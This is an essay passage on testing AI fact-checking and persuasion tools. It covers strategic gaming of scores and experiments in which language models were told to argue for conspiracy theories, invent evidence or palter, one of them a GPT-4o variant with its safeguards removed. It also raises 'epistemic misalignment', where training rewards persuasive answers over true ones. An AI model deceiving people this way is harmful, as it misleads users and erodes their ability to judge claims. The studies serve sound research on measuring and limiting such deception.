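The model's prosecutor can't hide a result after seeing it, as a company often can, but has the unusual advantage of knowing exactly what the judge believes beforehand. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge always needs a 50% chance of guilt to convict, the share of guilty defendants could be anything from 20% to 70%. It would be 20% if half of those convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent,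 and about 70% if everyone convicted was guilty and so were nearly half of those acquitted.

A prosecutor who guesses wrong can lose every conviction. If only 20% of defendants are guilty, the investigation that worked when 30% were guilty incriminates 20 guilty people and about 34 innocent ones out of every 100 defendants. An incriminating result then means a 37% chance of guilt, so the judge acquits everybody. Deceivers who know little about their audience may therefore do much worse than the standard model predicts.

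### Designing for people who will game the score

In the prosecutor example, the deceiver chooses which genuine evidence to produce. With a rhetoric highlighter or an AI reviewer, people can also alter what the tool measures. Economists and computer scientists have studied how to design a test when the people taking it will respond to its rules.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a school that learns that the number of books in a child's home predicts success. If the school uses this to choose pupils, parents can fill an attic with unread books. The paper models this as a game between a Jury, who publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant, who changes what the Jury sees if acceptance is worth more than the money or effort this takes. The Jury wants to judge the Contestant's original situation correctly, so it picks the rule that will work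 best after the Contestant has responded.

Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents are willing to buy up to 60 more. With a cut-off of 100, children from any home with 40 or more books can get in. With a cut-off of 160, a home with 100 books can reach the cut-off but a home with 99 can't, so the school admits exactly the children it wants. Yet the cut-off of 100 would score best on an ordinary accuracy test, in which nobody buys books.

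The stricter rule burdens honest people. A family that really had 100 books must now buy 60 more because the school expects everyone to cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, find the same pattern when an evaluator must approve or reject applicants who can secretly falsify their inputs. The evaluator's best test demands more than the real standard, so qualified applicants exaggerate in order to pass. They call this productive falsification.

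Their best test also gives unqualified applicants some chance of approval, which can reduce cheating. Suppose approval is worth 10 to an applicant and faking a qualified application costs 6. If an honest application from an unqualified person always fails, that person gains 4 by faking. If it passes 45% of the time, applying honestly is worth 4.5, more than faking would gain, so the person stops faking. The approver then accepts 45% of these applicants instead of all of them. A fact-checker that deliberately let through nearly half of all misleading articles would be very hard to defend in public, so builders will probably find the higher standard more useful than random approval.

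An earlier discussion paper, also called *Test Design under Falsification*, warns that the best test under covert falsification may be wasteful for society, because applicants can put so many resources into falsifying. Differential balance does not count this waste. If honest authors spend hours rewriting accurate articles to get past a highlighter, the tool may have a positive balance and still waste a lot of time.

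Testing people more intensively doesn't avoid the problem. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer who keeps an applicant on probation and chooses how to test them at each moment. A bad applicant can put effort into imitating a good one. The employer can deter this only by limiting how much the tests reveal, since a more informative test gives the bad applicant more reason to cheat. Similarly, if a fact-checker's verdict decides whether an article reaches millions of people, authors have a strong reason to study the fact-checker.

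### Goodhart's law for published scores

A published score is especially easy to exploit. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once people make it their goal. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) distinguishes a person's natural score from the score measured after the person has tried to influence it. For example, some families give false addresses to get their children into popular schools, and doctors have put patients on more intensive treatments to move them up organ waiting lists.

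Forethought's reliability tracker, which would score public figures on their past statements, faces the same problem. Suppose a commentator has made 100 claims, 30 of them false, and scores 70%. The commentator then posts 200 safe claims, such as the dates of past elections, and the score rises to 90% even though all 30 false claims are still online. Deleting 20 of them would raise it further, and the tracker might count the deletion as an improvement.

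Forethought warns that a tracker could reward commentators for making dull statements and deleting old mistakes. It suggests also measuring who makes interesting claims and who deletes things. These metrics would stop the crudest tricks, but commentators could game them too, because they can learn what the tool treats as interesting just as easily as what it treats as true.

Hiding the scoring rule gives limited protection. As Hardt and colleagues note, the details may leak, and outsiders can often infer the rule by watching whom it accepts. Secrecy also conflicts with the openness a tracker needs for people to trust it. A better defence is to score things a deceiver can't change without giving up the deception, such as misquotations.

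Goodhart's law can apply to builders too. If they compete for the highest balance on a public set of claims, they may tune their tools to those particular claims, so each round needs new ones.

### Who uses the tool, and how often

Adaptation also changes who uses a tool. As with the writing assistant described earlier, a tool with a positive balance can do net harm if deceivers use it more than honest people do. Suppose it makes each honest argument 6 points more persuasive and each deceptive one 3 points more persuasive. If deceivers use it three times as often, deceptive arguments gain 9 points in total for every 6 that honest arguments gain.

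The builder can include use by multiplying each effect by the number of times people use the tool for that purpose:

net effect = (honest uses × gain per honest use) − (deceptive uses × gain per deceptive use)

In this example, the net effect turns negative when deceivers use the tool more than twice as often as honest people, because 6 is twice 3. Nobody can know the real ratio before release, but a builder can judge whether two to one is likely. That ratio seems unlikely for a plugin that students use to check citations, but quite possible for a service that writes thousands of persuasive messages an hour.

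Prices and limits affect the ratio too. Suppose people use the tool for 100 honest arguments and 150 deceptive ones a day. The net effect is 600 − 450 = +150. Now suppose the builder introduces a fee that drives away half the honest users, who are mostly unpaid volunteers. The deceivers all stay because they can charge the fee to their clients. The net effect becomes 300 − 450 = −150. A daily limit on each account could have the opposite effect, because it mainly restricts people who produce messages in bulk, unless they can easily open more accounts.

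A builder who tests only the effect per use would see no difference between the free version, the paid version and the version with a limit.

### Attacks on the tool's reputation

Deceivers can also try to stop readers from trusting the tool. Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack the ratings and perhaps launch rival tools. AI makes both easier, and Forethought warns that people could use it to generate high-quality material that casts doubt on truth-finding tools, or to sabotage the tools directly.

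The paltering example shows how much such an attack would achieve. Suppose only some readers still trust the tool, and everyone sees the same argument. Fabrication works on readers who ignore the flags, so it becomes the better method for deceivers once fewer than about 45% of readers trust the tool. Above that level, deceivers keep paltering, so even readers who ignore the tool don't see fabrications. Cutting trust from 100% to 50% therefore lowers the balance only from +4.2 to +4.1. Cutting it to 20% brings back fabrication and lowers the balance to +1.8.

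This protection disappears if deceivers can send different messages to different people. They will palter to readers who trust the tool and fabricate for the rest. When 50% of readers trust the tool, the balance is +2.1, half its original value. So a tool that works well against public speeches may give much less protection against targeted advertising.

A rival tool can do more damage than lost trust, because its users are worse off than people with no tool. For example, a rival might flag half of all true arguments and only 5% of fabrications. Among its users, true arguments would lose 6 points and fabrications 0.6, a balance of −5.4. If every reader uses one tool or the other and deceivers tailor their messages, the rival cancels out the good tool's benefit once about 44% of readers use it.

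Forethought thinks that a scoring method outsiders can audit is probably essential for trust. It would let a journalist check whether complaints about the tool are fair, and would make a dishonest rival easier to expose. However, it would also show deceivers how to raise their scores. Builders have to decide whether distrust or gaming is the worse threat to their product, and the answer may differ between a reliability tracker, which depends heavily on its reputation, and a private writing aid.

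### How much to trust the models

The obvious objection is that the numbers are guesses. Nobody knows how persuasive paltering will be after a few years of effort, and it may be more persuasive than expected if AI models turn out to be good at it. A builder who wants to release a tool can choose figures that make it look safe.

The models also assume that people reason far better than most of us do. Grossman's buyers work out what every possible seller would have written on the label, and Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge updates beliefs perfectly. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, real receivers often failed at a much simpler task. Deceivers aren't ideal reasoners either, and many will keep fabricating out of habit, at least for a while. If only half of them switch in the paltering example, false claims gain an average of 4.8 points and the balance is +6.6, about midway between the figures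 before and after full adaptation.

The choice of model can also decide the answer. A builder who relies on disclosure games will expect sceptical readers to defeat paltering, while one who relies on Bayesian persuasion will expect selected evidence to mislead even perfect reasoners. The models differ mainly in when the deceiver chooses. Grossman's seller, in a disclosure game, already knows the facts and decides what to reveal. The prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion decides what to investigate before knowing the result, so the judge has no hidden evidence to suspect. The builder has to work out which situation is closer to what the tool's users will face.

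Defenders of modelling can reply that it's enough to look for the conditions under which the balance changes sign, then ask how close the tool is to them, without predicting the exact balance. This table gives the balance in the paltering example after deceivers switch, for different guesses about two of the example's numbers.

| | Tool flags 5% of true arguments | Tool flags 15% | Tool flags 30% |
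|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering moves belief 8 points | +4.2 | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| Paltering moves belief 10 points | +2.4 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Paltering moves belief 12 points | +0.6 | −0.6 | −2.4 |

If deceivers kept fabricating, the balance would be at least +6.0 in all nine cases, so an ordinary test would approve every version of the tool. In the model, three of the nine cases end up favouring falsehood once deceivers adapt. The model also helps the builder decide where to put the remaining effort. If the tool flags only 5% of true arguments, the balance stays slightly positive even if paltering is very strong. If it flags 30%, the builder urgently needs to know how strong paltering is.

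The builder can replace some of the guesses with measurements. To estimate how much paltering changes readers' beliefs, the builder can pay deceivers to mislead readers without making false statements. The builder can also test the tool on matched true and false claims to measure how often it flags each kind of argument. The main numbers left to guess are how many deceivers will switch to paltering and how often they will use the tool.

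A rough guess about how deceivers will adapt can also be better than ignoring adaptation. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They used only three levels to rate how much of a burden changing each feature of a post would be for a spammer. For instance, they assumed that removing a link would hurt a spammer's business but that adding words would be almost no burden. They then deliberately made the burdens in the test different from the ones their method assumed. Their classifier still beat a standard one that ignored gaming, even when the spammers did only a little gaming. The spammers' responses came from a formula, though, so the experiment shows that the method can work when the assumed burdens are wrong, but it doesn't test the method against tricks nobody thought of.

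A builder can also learn how hard it is for people to adapt by watching how they respond. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the designer publishes a rule, sees how people change their behaviour, and adjusts the rule in the next round. The paper compares each series of rules with the best single rule the designer could have chosen, taking into account that people would have responded differently to that rule. In a limited release, a builder could similarly change the highlighter's flags every few weeks and record how authors edit their text in response. If authors quickly remove loaded language but leave their misquotations alone, the builder has learned that the flags for loaded language are easier to avoid.

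## Whether AI argument favours truth without special design

Running all four tests takes time and money. If AI argument favours the truth by default, a builder may need only a light check for faults.

Without special design, AI argument could plausibly favour either truth or falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, point out that people aren't especially gullible and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, which should help the side with better evidence. But lying could also be an advantage, because a liar can say whatever is most convincing, whether or not it's true.

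Early evidence supported the view that AI argument favours truth without special design. Writing for Forethought in 2024, Finnveden based a hopeful remark about asymmetric persuasion on the "web of lies" evaluation from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The models it tested are now several generations old, and later experiments have mostly found either no advantage for truth or one only under certain conditions.

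### Arguing for and against the same claim

Costello and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They kept people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each person then had a text conversation with an AI that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Afterwards, people rated their belief again. Anyone whose AI had argued for the theory then talked to another AI, which corrected the first one's false claims.

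The first three experiments had 2,724 participants and used GPT-4o. One used a version given extra training to remove its safeguards, and another used the standard version. The instructions in both allowed the AI to invent evidence. In the third, the instructions told it to be accurate, which changed the result. A fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, again allowed invention and tested four leading models of early 2026. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly refused to argue for the theories. The table gives the average change in belief for the others. The truth advantage is the fall in belief when the AI argues against a theory minus the rise when it argues for it.

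| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 | −17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 | −25.3 | +9.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 | −18.5 | −2.4 |

Neither version of GPT-4o was significantly more persuasive on one side than the other, and OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The three newer models moved people by about 20 points on average in either direction. They seem more persuasive in general but no better at favouring the truth, although the participants also differed between experiments. The gaps for Claude and Gemini are each a little over twice their standard error and are in opposite directions, so I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from either.

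The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues had a similar result. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer, accuracy rose 12.2 points to 82.4%, and when it argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell 15.1 points to 55.1%. Claude therefore helped false answers more than true ones, for a balance of −2.9 points.

However, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, people who already get 70% right can gain only 30 percentage points but lose 70. Odds allow for this better than percentages do. Claude multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.0 when it argued for one, and the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.9 when it argued for one of those. On this scale, it was almost equally persuasive on both sides. The same calculation for DeepSeek v3, a model that Liu and colleagues tested in a second study, gives about 1.7 for right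 answers and 2.2 for wrong ones, so that model may have been more persuasive when it argued for wrong answers.

The conspiracy experiments keep the topic constant by having an AI argue for or against the same theory, but they don't match true claims with false ones, because the theories are nearly always false. An AI arguing for a theory can tell people surprising things and agree with their existing suspicions, while an AI arguing against it has to contradict those suspicions. These differences could hide a real advantage for the truth. Some of the theories people named, such as the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, are also still in dispute. A matched test would add true claims of the same kind, such as documented government cover-ups, so that the honest AI sometimes had to argue that a conspiracy was real.

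### Big shifts, sharing and ratings

Success can also be measured by how many people change their beliefs substantially, rather than by the average change. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory lowered their belief by 40 points or more, while 8% of those who heard the case for one raised theirs by that much. Arguing for a theory more often produced a small rise. Costello and colleagues suggest that it persuaded many people the theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely. The scale may explain part of this, since people started at about 55 on average and had more room to fall than to rise. But the newer models also produced more of these large shifts when they argued against theories.

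Truth had a much larger advantage when the researchers measured what people would post rather than what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After hearing the case for it, the share willing to post in its favour rose by less than 9 points with Claude or Grok and hardly changed with Gemini, and none of these three changes was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can harm their reputation. Nobody posted anything in the experiment, but a builder who measured only belief would miss this difference.

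User ratings are much less helpful. In the first two experiments, people rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories more highly than the one that debunked them. They thought it made stronger arguments (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5 in the first experiment), told them more they hadn't heard before, and was more collaborative. They didn't consider it any more biased, and their trust in AI rose more. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and left out conversations in which the AI hadn't followed its instructions, the debunking AI had slightly better ratings. A builder therefore can't judge whether a tool is honest by how satisfied its users are.

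### Why facts don't settle it

These results are puzzling if AI persuades people mainly by giving them facts, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) conclude in *Just the Facts*. They ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, most of them strongly, and removed one feature of the debunking conversation at a time. The full conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. It worked about as well when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or had the AI write half as much. Telling the AI to inform people rather than persuade them made no clear difference either.

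But when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 otherwise. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message written for the individual had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. Rapport and repeated exchanges therefore seem to matter much less than content. However, the comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources, precision and reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of facts.

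This does not necessarily favour truth, because false claims can come with facts too. *Just the Facts* tested only arguments against conspiracy theories. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an AI argue for conspiracy theories, it also cited names, numbers and documents. One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The AI cited supposedly classified documents and laboratory tests that had found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air, and the participant's belief rose from 49% to 99%.

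Few people can check a factual claim during a five-minute chat, so an invented fact can persuade them much as a real one does. Alexander expected debate to favour the truth because the side that is right can present better evidence, but this helps only if the audience can tell good evidence from bad. A confident tone may matter too. Liu and colleagues found a correlation, though not proof of cause, between Claude's advantage over human persuaders and its use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely", which an AI can add to a false claim as easily as to a true one.

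An assistant that adds facts to arguments may therefore help both sides about equally, while one that also checks those facts is more likely to favour true claims.

### What the listener already knows

People who know something about a subject can do some of that checking themselves. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in most cases GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. The researchers had told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

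Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the person's first answer, choosing ones where the AI's past record couldn't distort the comparison. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the AI won people over 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, and that the size of this gap depended on how confident people had been.

| Confidence in first answer | AI persuades people who were wrong | AI persuades people who were right | Truth advantage |
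|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

The advantage of arguing for the truth grew as people's confidence rose because those who were confident and right held on to their answers. They presumably knew enough to see what was wrong with the AI's argument. The AI's arguments for the truth persuaded people who were confident and wrong nearly as easily as people who were unsure.

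This analysis was exploratory, but it helps explain the other results. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure about a theory, the group in which Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage. The participants in *Just the Facts* were confident and mostly wrong, and the AI still changed many of their minds. Neither study included people who firmly reject a conspiracy theory. If the pattern holds, it should be much harder for an AI to persuade such people to believe one. Testing this would help check the explanation.

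People probably turn to an assistant mostly when they're unsure, which is a problem for anyone building one. Only 21% of first answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

Jones and colleagues found no truth advantage when the AI gave only a hint, one line naming an answer without reasons. Among people who never learned whether their answers were right, 25% switched to the hint's answer when it was true and 32% when it was false. In conversation, the figures were 81% and 48%. The right answers therefore didn't simply look more plausible. Discussion seems to have exposed the weakness of the wrong ones, although the advisers who argued for true answers in this comparison had done so throughout. A hint lacks both reasons and a chance to ask questions, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. That matters for tools that write articles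 instead of holding conversations.

Human persuaders had a clearer truth advantage. In the fourth experiment, they succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a gap that wasn't quite significant (p = 0.06). The experiment had too few conversations to show that the human gap was really larger. But most of the human gap came from people who had to argue against the answer they had chosen. They succeeded 74% of the time if the answer they argued for was true and only 26% if it was false. People may be bad at defending something they think is wrong. If AI models don't share this weakness, debates between people could favour the truth for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

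### Learning which adviser to trust

Even if a single conversation doesn't favour the truth, people might learn over time to ignore an adviser who misleads them. Jones and colleagues tested this in their third experiment. For each person, the AI argued either for the right answer in all of the first four discussions or for the wrong one in all four. In the last discussion, it always argued for a wrong answer, on a question the person had got right with about 95% confidence. Some people learned the correct answer after every discussion and others never did. The table shows how often the AI changed people's minds in the last discussion.

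| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| People did not | 38% | 48% |

When people got feedback, they relied far more on the adviser that had been right. Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as one that had always been right, and the small difference could be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, on questions people were unsure about, the figures were 90% and 89%.

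People sometimes noticed the errors and followed the AI anyway. When people in the first experiment received feedback, they rated the consistently wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it still changed their minds in 61% of the last discussions. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

Feedback may also lead people to trust the AI too much. Two-thirds of the people who had seen the AI be right four times then let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost sure of. A deceiver could build trust with true claims, then use it to persuade people of a false one that matters.

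Liu and colleagues' results are a little more encouraging. Over ten questions, people became less likely to follow Claude to a wrong answer, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their willingness to follow it to a right one didn't clearly change. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. They seem to have used their own judgement to draw conclusions about Claude. Liu and colleagues paid people for correct answers and Jones and colleagues didn't, which may be why people in Jones and colleagues' study learned so much less.

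Clear corrections also worked in the first conspiracy experiment. After people learned that the AI had misled them and a second AI went through its false claims, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. A tool could similarly show users how earlier claims turned out. That would be fairly easy for weather forecasts and election predictions, but many political and historical disputes are never clearly settled.

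### Telling the AI to be accurate

In their third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues made a simple design change. They stopped allowing GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a conspiracy theory now raised belief by less than 5 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by about 11. The truth advantage was about 6 points, compared with 1 point for the standard version, which could invent evidence.

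Part of the improvement came from the AI failing to promote theories as instructed. This happened in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote one, often because it began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI followed its instructions, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard version's. Among conversations in which it would have been willing to argue for the theory, the truth advantage was 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1). So about half of the advantage seems to have come from the AI failing to promote the theories, and half from its weaker arguments when it did promote them.

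The experiment probably overstates what most builders would gain. Few honest builders would give an assistant permission to invent evidence, so adding an instruction to be accurate may change less for them. The researchers also didn't register the experiment in advance, and they compared its results with those of an earlier experiment instead of randomly assigning people to the two sets of instructions.

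The 7.6 points that remained are evidence that paltering, or misleading people with true statements, works well. In all three experiments with GPT-4o, most of what the AI said in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate, but it emphasised suggestive facts, left out context and placed true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief rose by 10.7 points with safeguards removed, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.1 with the instruction to be accurate.

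The figures of 11.9 and 7.6 points are close to the 12 and 8 that the earlier invented example assumed for fabrication and paltering. The match is weak evidence, since GPT-4o is an old model and may not have followed the instruction perfectly, but it does suggest that paltering can be a good substitute for lying.

AI models seem to mislead with true statements (palter) mainly when something stops them from lying. Jones and colleagues allowed their advisers to lie, and the AI made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations with human or AI advisers contained misleading statements but no false ones. The researchers who coded the conversations agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature they looked for. If trained readers struggle to agree on what is misleading, it will probably be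 hard to build a rhetoric highlighter that flags it reliably.

Some of the protection can come from the model itself. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, although it had the same permission to invent evidence as the other models. More often it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can make a capable model favour the truth by default, but the other three developers hadn't done so.

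A model may refuse to argue for a false claim on one subject and not on another. Across the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which it argued for a right one. All of these reversals came from the older model, GPT-4.5, and none from GPT-5 in 702 conversations. GPT-5 defended wrong answers about physics and probability, but GPT-5.2, a later model from the same company, usually wouldn't promote a conspiracy theory. A builder needs to test refusals on the subjects the tool will handle and report them separately from the strength of the arguments, because a good agent score difference may only mean that the model declined to argue for the false side.

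How much a builder can rely on AI argument to favour truth by default also depends on who uses the tool. If advocates use it to write arguments, the builder can choose a model that refuses to defend falsehoods, instruct it to be accurate, and check fairly easily whether this works. A tool for readers has to handle any argument they come across, including those that deceivers wrote with a model less likely to refuse. Its builder therefore can't assume that truth will have an advantage and has to test whether the tool creates one.

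## Which tests predict effects in real use

Predictive validity is how well a tool's test results forecast its effect in real use. It covers both the ranking of several tools and the size of their effects. Suppose three tools have balances of +20, +10 and +5 points in a trial, and +4, +2 and +1 after release. The trial ranked them correctly but overstated every effect fivefold. A builder could use it to choose the best of the three, but not to decide whether any of them is worth using. A builder with only one tool will care most about whether the trial gets the sign right, since a tool that helps true claims more than false ones in the trial might do the opposite in real use.

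### From the trial to ordinary use

Trials use questions with known answers, but people often want help with questions on which even professionals disagree. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examines about 1.7 million fact-check requests that X users made to two AI chatbots in 2025. When professional fact-checkers rated 100 of the posts, they agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so the answer key for posts like these depends partly on who wrote it. A builder can avoid this problem by testing only on clear cases, but then the trial leaves out many of the posts that people ask about.

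Recruits also look at the tool because someone is paying them to. Other people choose whether to install it, and then whether to look at it. A rough calculation allows for this:

effect in use = share of people who use the tool × share of claims they use it on × effect per use

If a tool has a balance of +10 points in a trial, 40% of people keep it switched on, and they read its output for about 30% of the claims they read, the effect in real use is 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = +1.2 points. This assumes people who keep the tool gain as much as the trial participants did. They may gain less if most of them were already careful readers.

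Most trials also last a single session, so they miss changes that appear later. The effects that Hoes and colleagues measured disappeared within a week, and the chatbot users whom Rani and colleagues followed for a month got worse at judging new items on their own.

### The sceptics' case

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden want people to build reasoning tools, but their Forethought article, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, gives many of the reasons to doubt that tests will catch a bad one. They expect AI systems to do more and more of the development, and those systems need a score to optimize. On conceptual questions, where ground truth is missing, that score may measure what people find helpful, so training could reward persuasive answers instead of true ones. A trial that asked similar people whether the tool had helped would have the same flaw, so the tool would pass. Forethought uses the term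 "epistemic misalignment" for tools that mislead people in this way without being noticed.

The article doesn't claim that every tool has this problem. Most tools can become fairly useful through the underlying model's common sense. The risk grows as developers try to make a tool excellent at a task nobody can score.

Using AI to judge the AI may not help, because the judge can also have errors. Suppose each generation of AI judges adds 1 point of bias and also inherits some from the generation that trained it. If each generation inherits half of the earlier bias, the total never exceeds 2 points. If each inherits all of it and increases it by 10%, the total reaches almost 16 points after ten generations. A builder would need an independent source of truth to tell which was happening.

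The other worry is trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted, so an early tool can keep its lead after better ones appear. Its makers may have a political agenda, or it may be mediocre and recommend itself over its rivals. Users can't be relied on to notice. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback followed an always-wrong adviser about as readily as an always-right one.

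Testing a tool against no tool doesn't measure the harm from lock-in. Suppose 80% of people use a tool with a balance of +2 and would otherwise have used one with a balance of +8. The early tool passes its test, but it leaves the average balance across the whole population 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points lower than it would have been. Forethought thinks this danger is greatest for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. If automation makes computing power the main requirement, they lose that advantage.

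### Forecasts, audits and staged release

Forecasting questions keep a builder from choosing claims that suit the tool, because nobody knows the answers during the test. The builder asks people how likely various events are, with and without the tool, and waits to see which ones happen. Suppose the tool raises average confidence from 60% to 68% for events that happen and lowers it from 30% to 27% for events that don't. Its balance is 8 − (−3) = +11 points.

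Forethought also suggests training models only on data from before a certain date, then testing them on later events. Testers then don't have to wait for outcomes, but this works only for the AI, since human participants will remember what happened. Forecasts also don't settle moral or conceptual disputes, and very long-range forecasts are nearly as hard to check as the claims in those disputes. A tool that helps people predict next month's inflation figure may not help them judge arguments about whether inflation is unfair.

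Audits let outsiders inspect how a tool reaches its verdicts. Forethought proposes that evaluations be published by organisations that lack the money to build tools but have better incentives than the companies that do. An auditor can find out whether a fact-checker ignores certain newspapers or treats its owner's critics more harshly. But on an open question, an auditor who shares the builder's mistaken assumptions will probably approve the tool.

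Staged release means giving the tool to a small group first, measuring what happens, and extending it only if the results are good. If the builder picks the group at random, they can compare it with everyone else. The builder can also see who switches the tool off, and can withdraw it before many people depend on it. But deceivers have little reason to adapt to a tool that 1% of readers use, so results may be better in early stages than in later ones.

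Waiting to release a tool also has risks. Forethought argues that some tool will get the advantage of being first, and that if everyone worried about lock-in holds back, it will come from someone less careful. Early versions can also produce feedback from real users, which is a fair argument for releasing early to a few people but a weaker one for releasing to everybody.

### Prebunking videos

Some of the most direct comparisons between laboratory and field involve short videos that teach people to recognise manipulation. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five such videos, each about 90 seconds long. In the first five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten social media posts. About half the posts used the manipulation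 technique being tested, and the rest were neutral versions.

They then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, a random 30% of viewers saw a headline and a question asking which manipulation technique, if any, the headline contained. A matched group who hadn't seen the advertisement answered the same questions, for a total of 22,632 answers. In this table, the laboratory figures are in standard deviations. The YouTube figures use a similar scale for percentages, on which 0.10 is about 5 percentage points if half of people answer correctly.

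| Video | Recognising the technique, laboratory | Trusting the right posts, laboratory | Recognising the technique, YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

Both effects appeared in the field, at about a tenth and a fifth of their laboratory size. Some of this drop comes from how the effects were measured. A score averaged over ten posts varies less by chance than one answer to one question, which makes the laboratory effect look larger in standard deviations. All the YouTube headlines were manipulative, so the field trial couldn't show whether viewers had started to see false dichotomies where there were none.

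The two videos ranked in the same order in both settings, but two tools would do that half the time by chance. The laboratory order was also unclear, because when Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the emotional language experiment a year later, the effect was 0.67, almost the same as for false dichotomies.

Recognising a technique when someone asks about it is also easier than noticing it unprompted. Researchers have tested inoculation in simulated social media feeds, which are closer to real use, but the results conflict. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, found that inoculation reduced engagement with misinformation among 2,430 people in Britain. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, found much less benefit.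 A rhetoric highlighter would avoid part of the difficulty of noticing techniques unprompted, because it marks them for the reader.

### Why a field trial can mislead

A field trial can fail even when the laboratory result was right. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran the emotional language video as an advertisement on Twitter (now X), targeting a list of 967,640 accounts. They hoped viewers would post less angry and fearful material and share fewer unreliable sources, but they found no such change.

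The platform showed the advertisements to only part of the list, and only about 7.5% of the sample could have seen one. The researchers couldn't tell which accounts those were, so they had to compare the whole groups. A 5% effect on viewers would appear as a difference of less than 0.4% between them. Detecting it would take (1/0.075)², or about 178, times as many people as a trial in which everyone watched.

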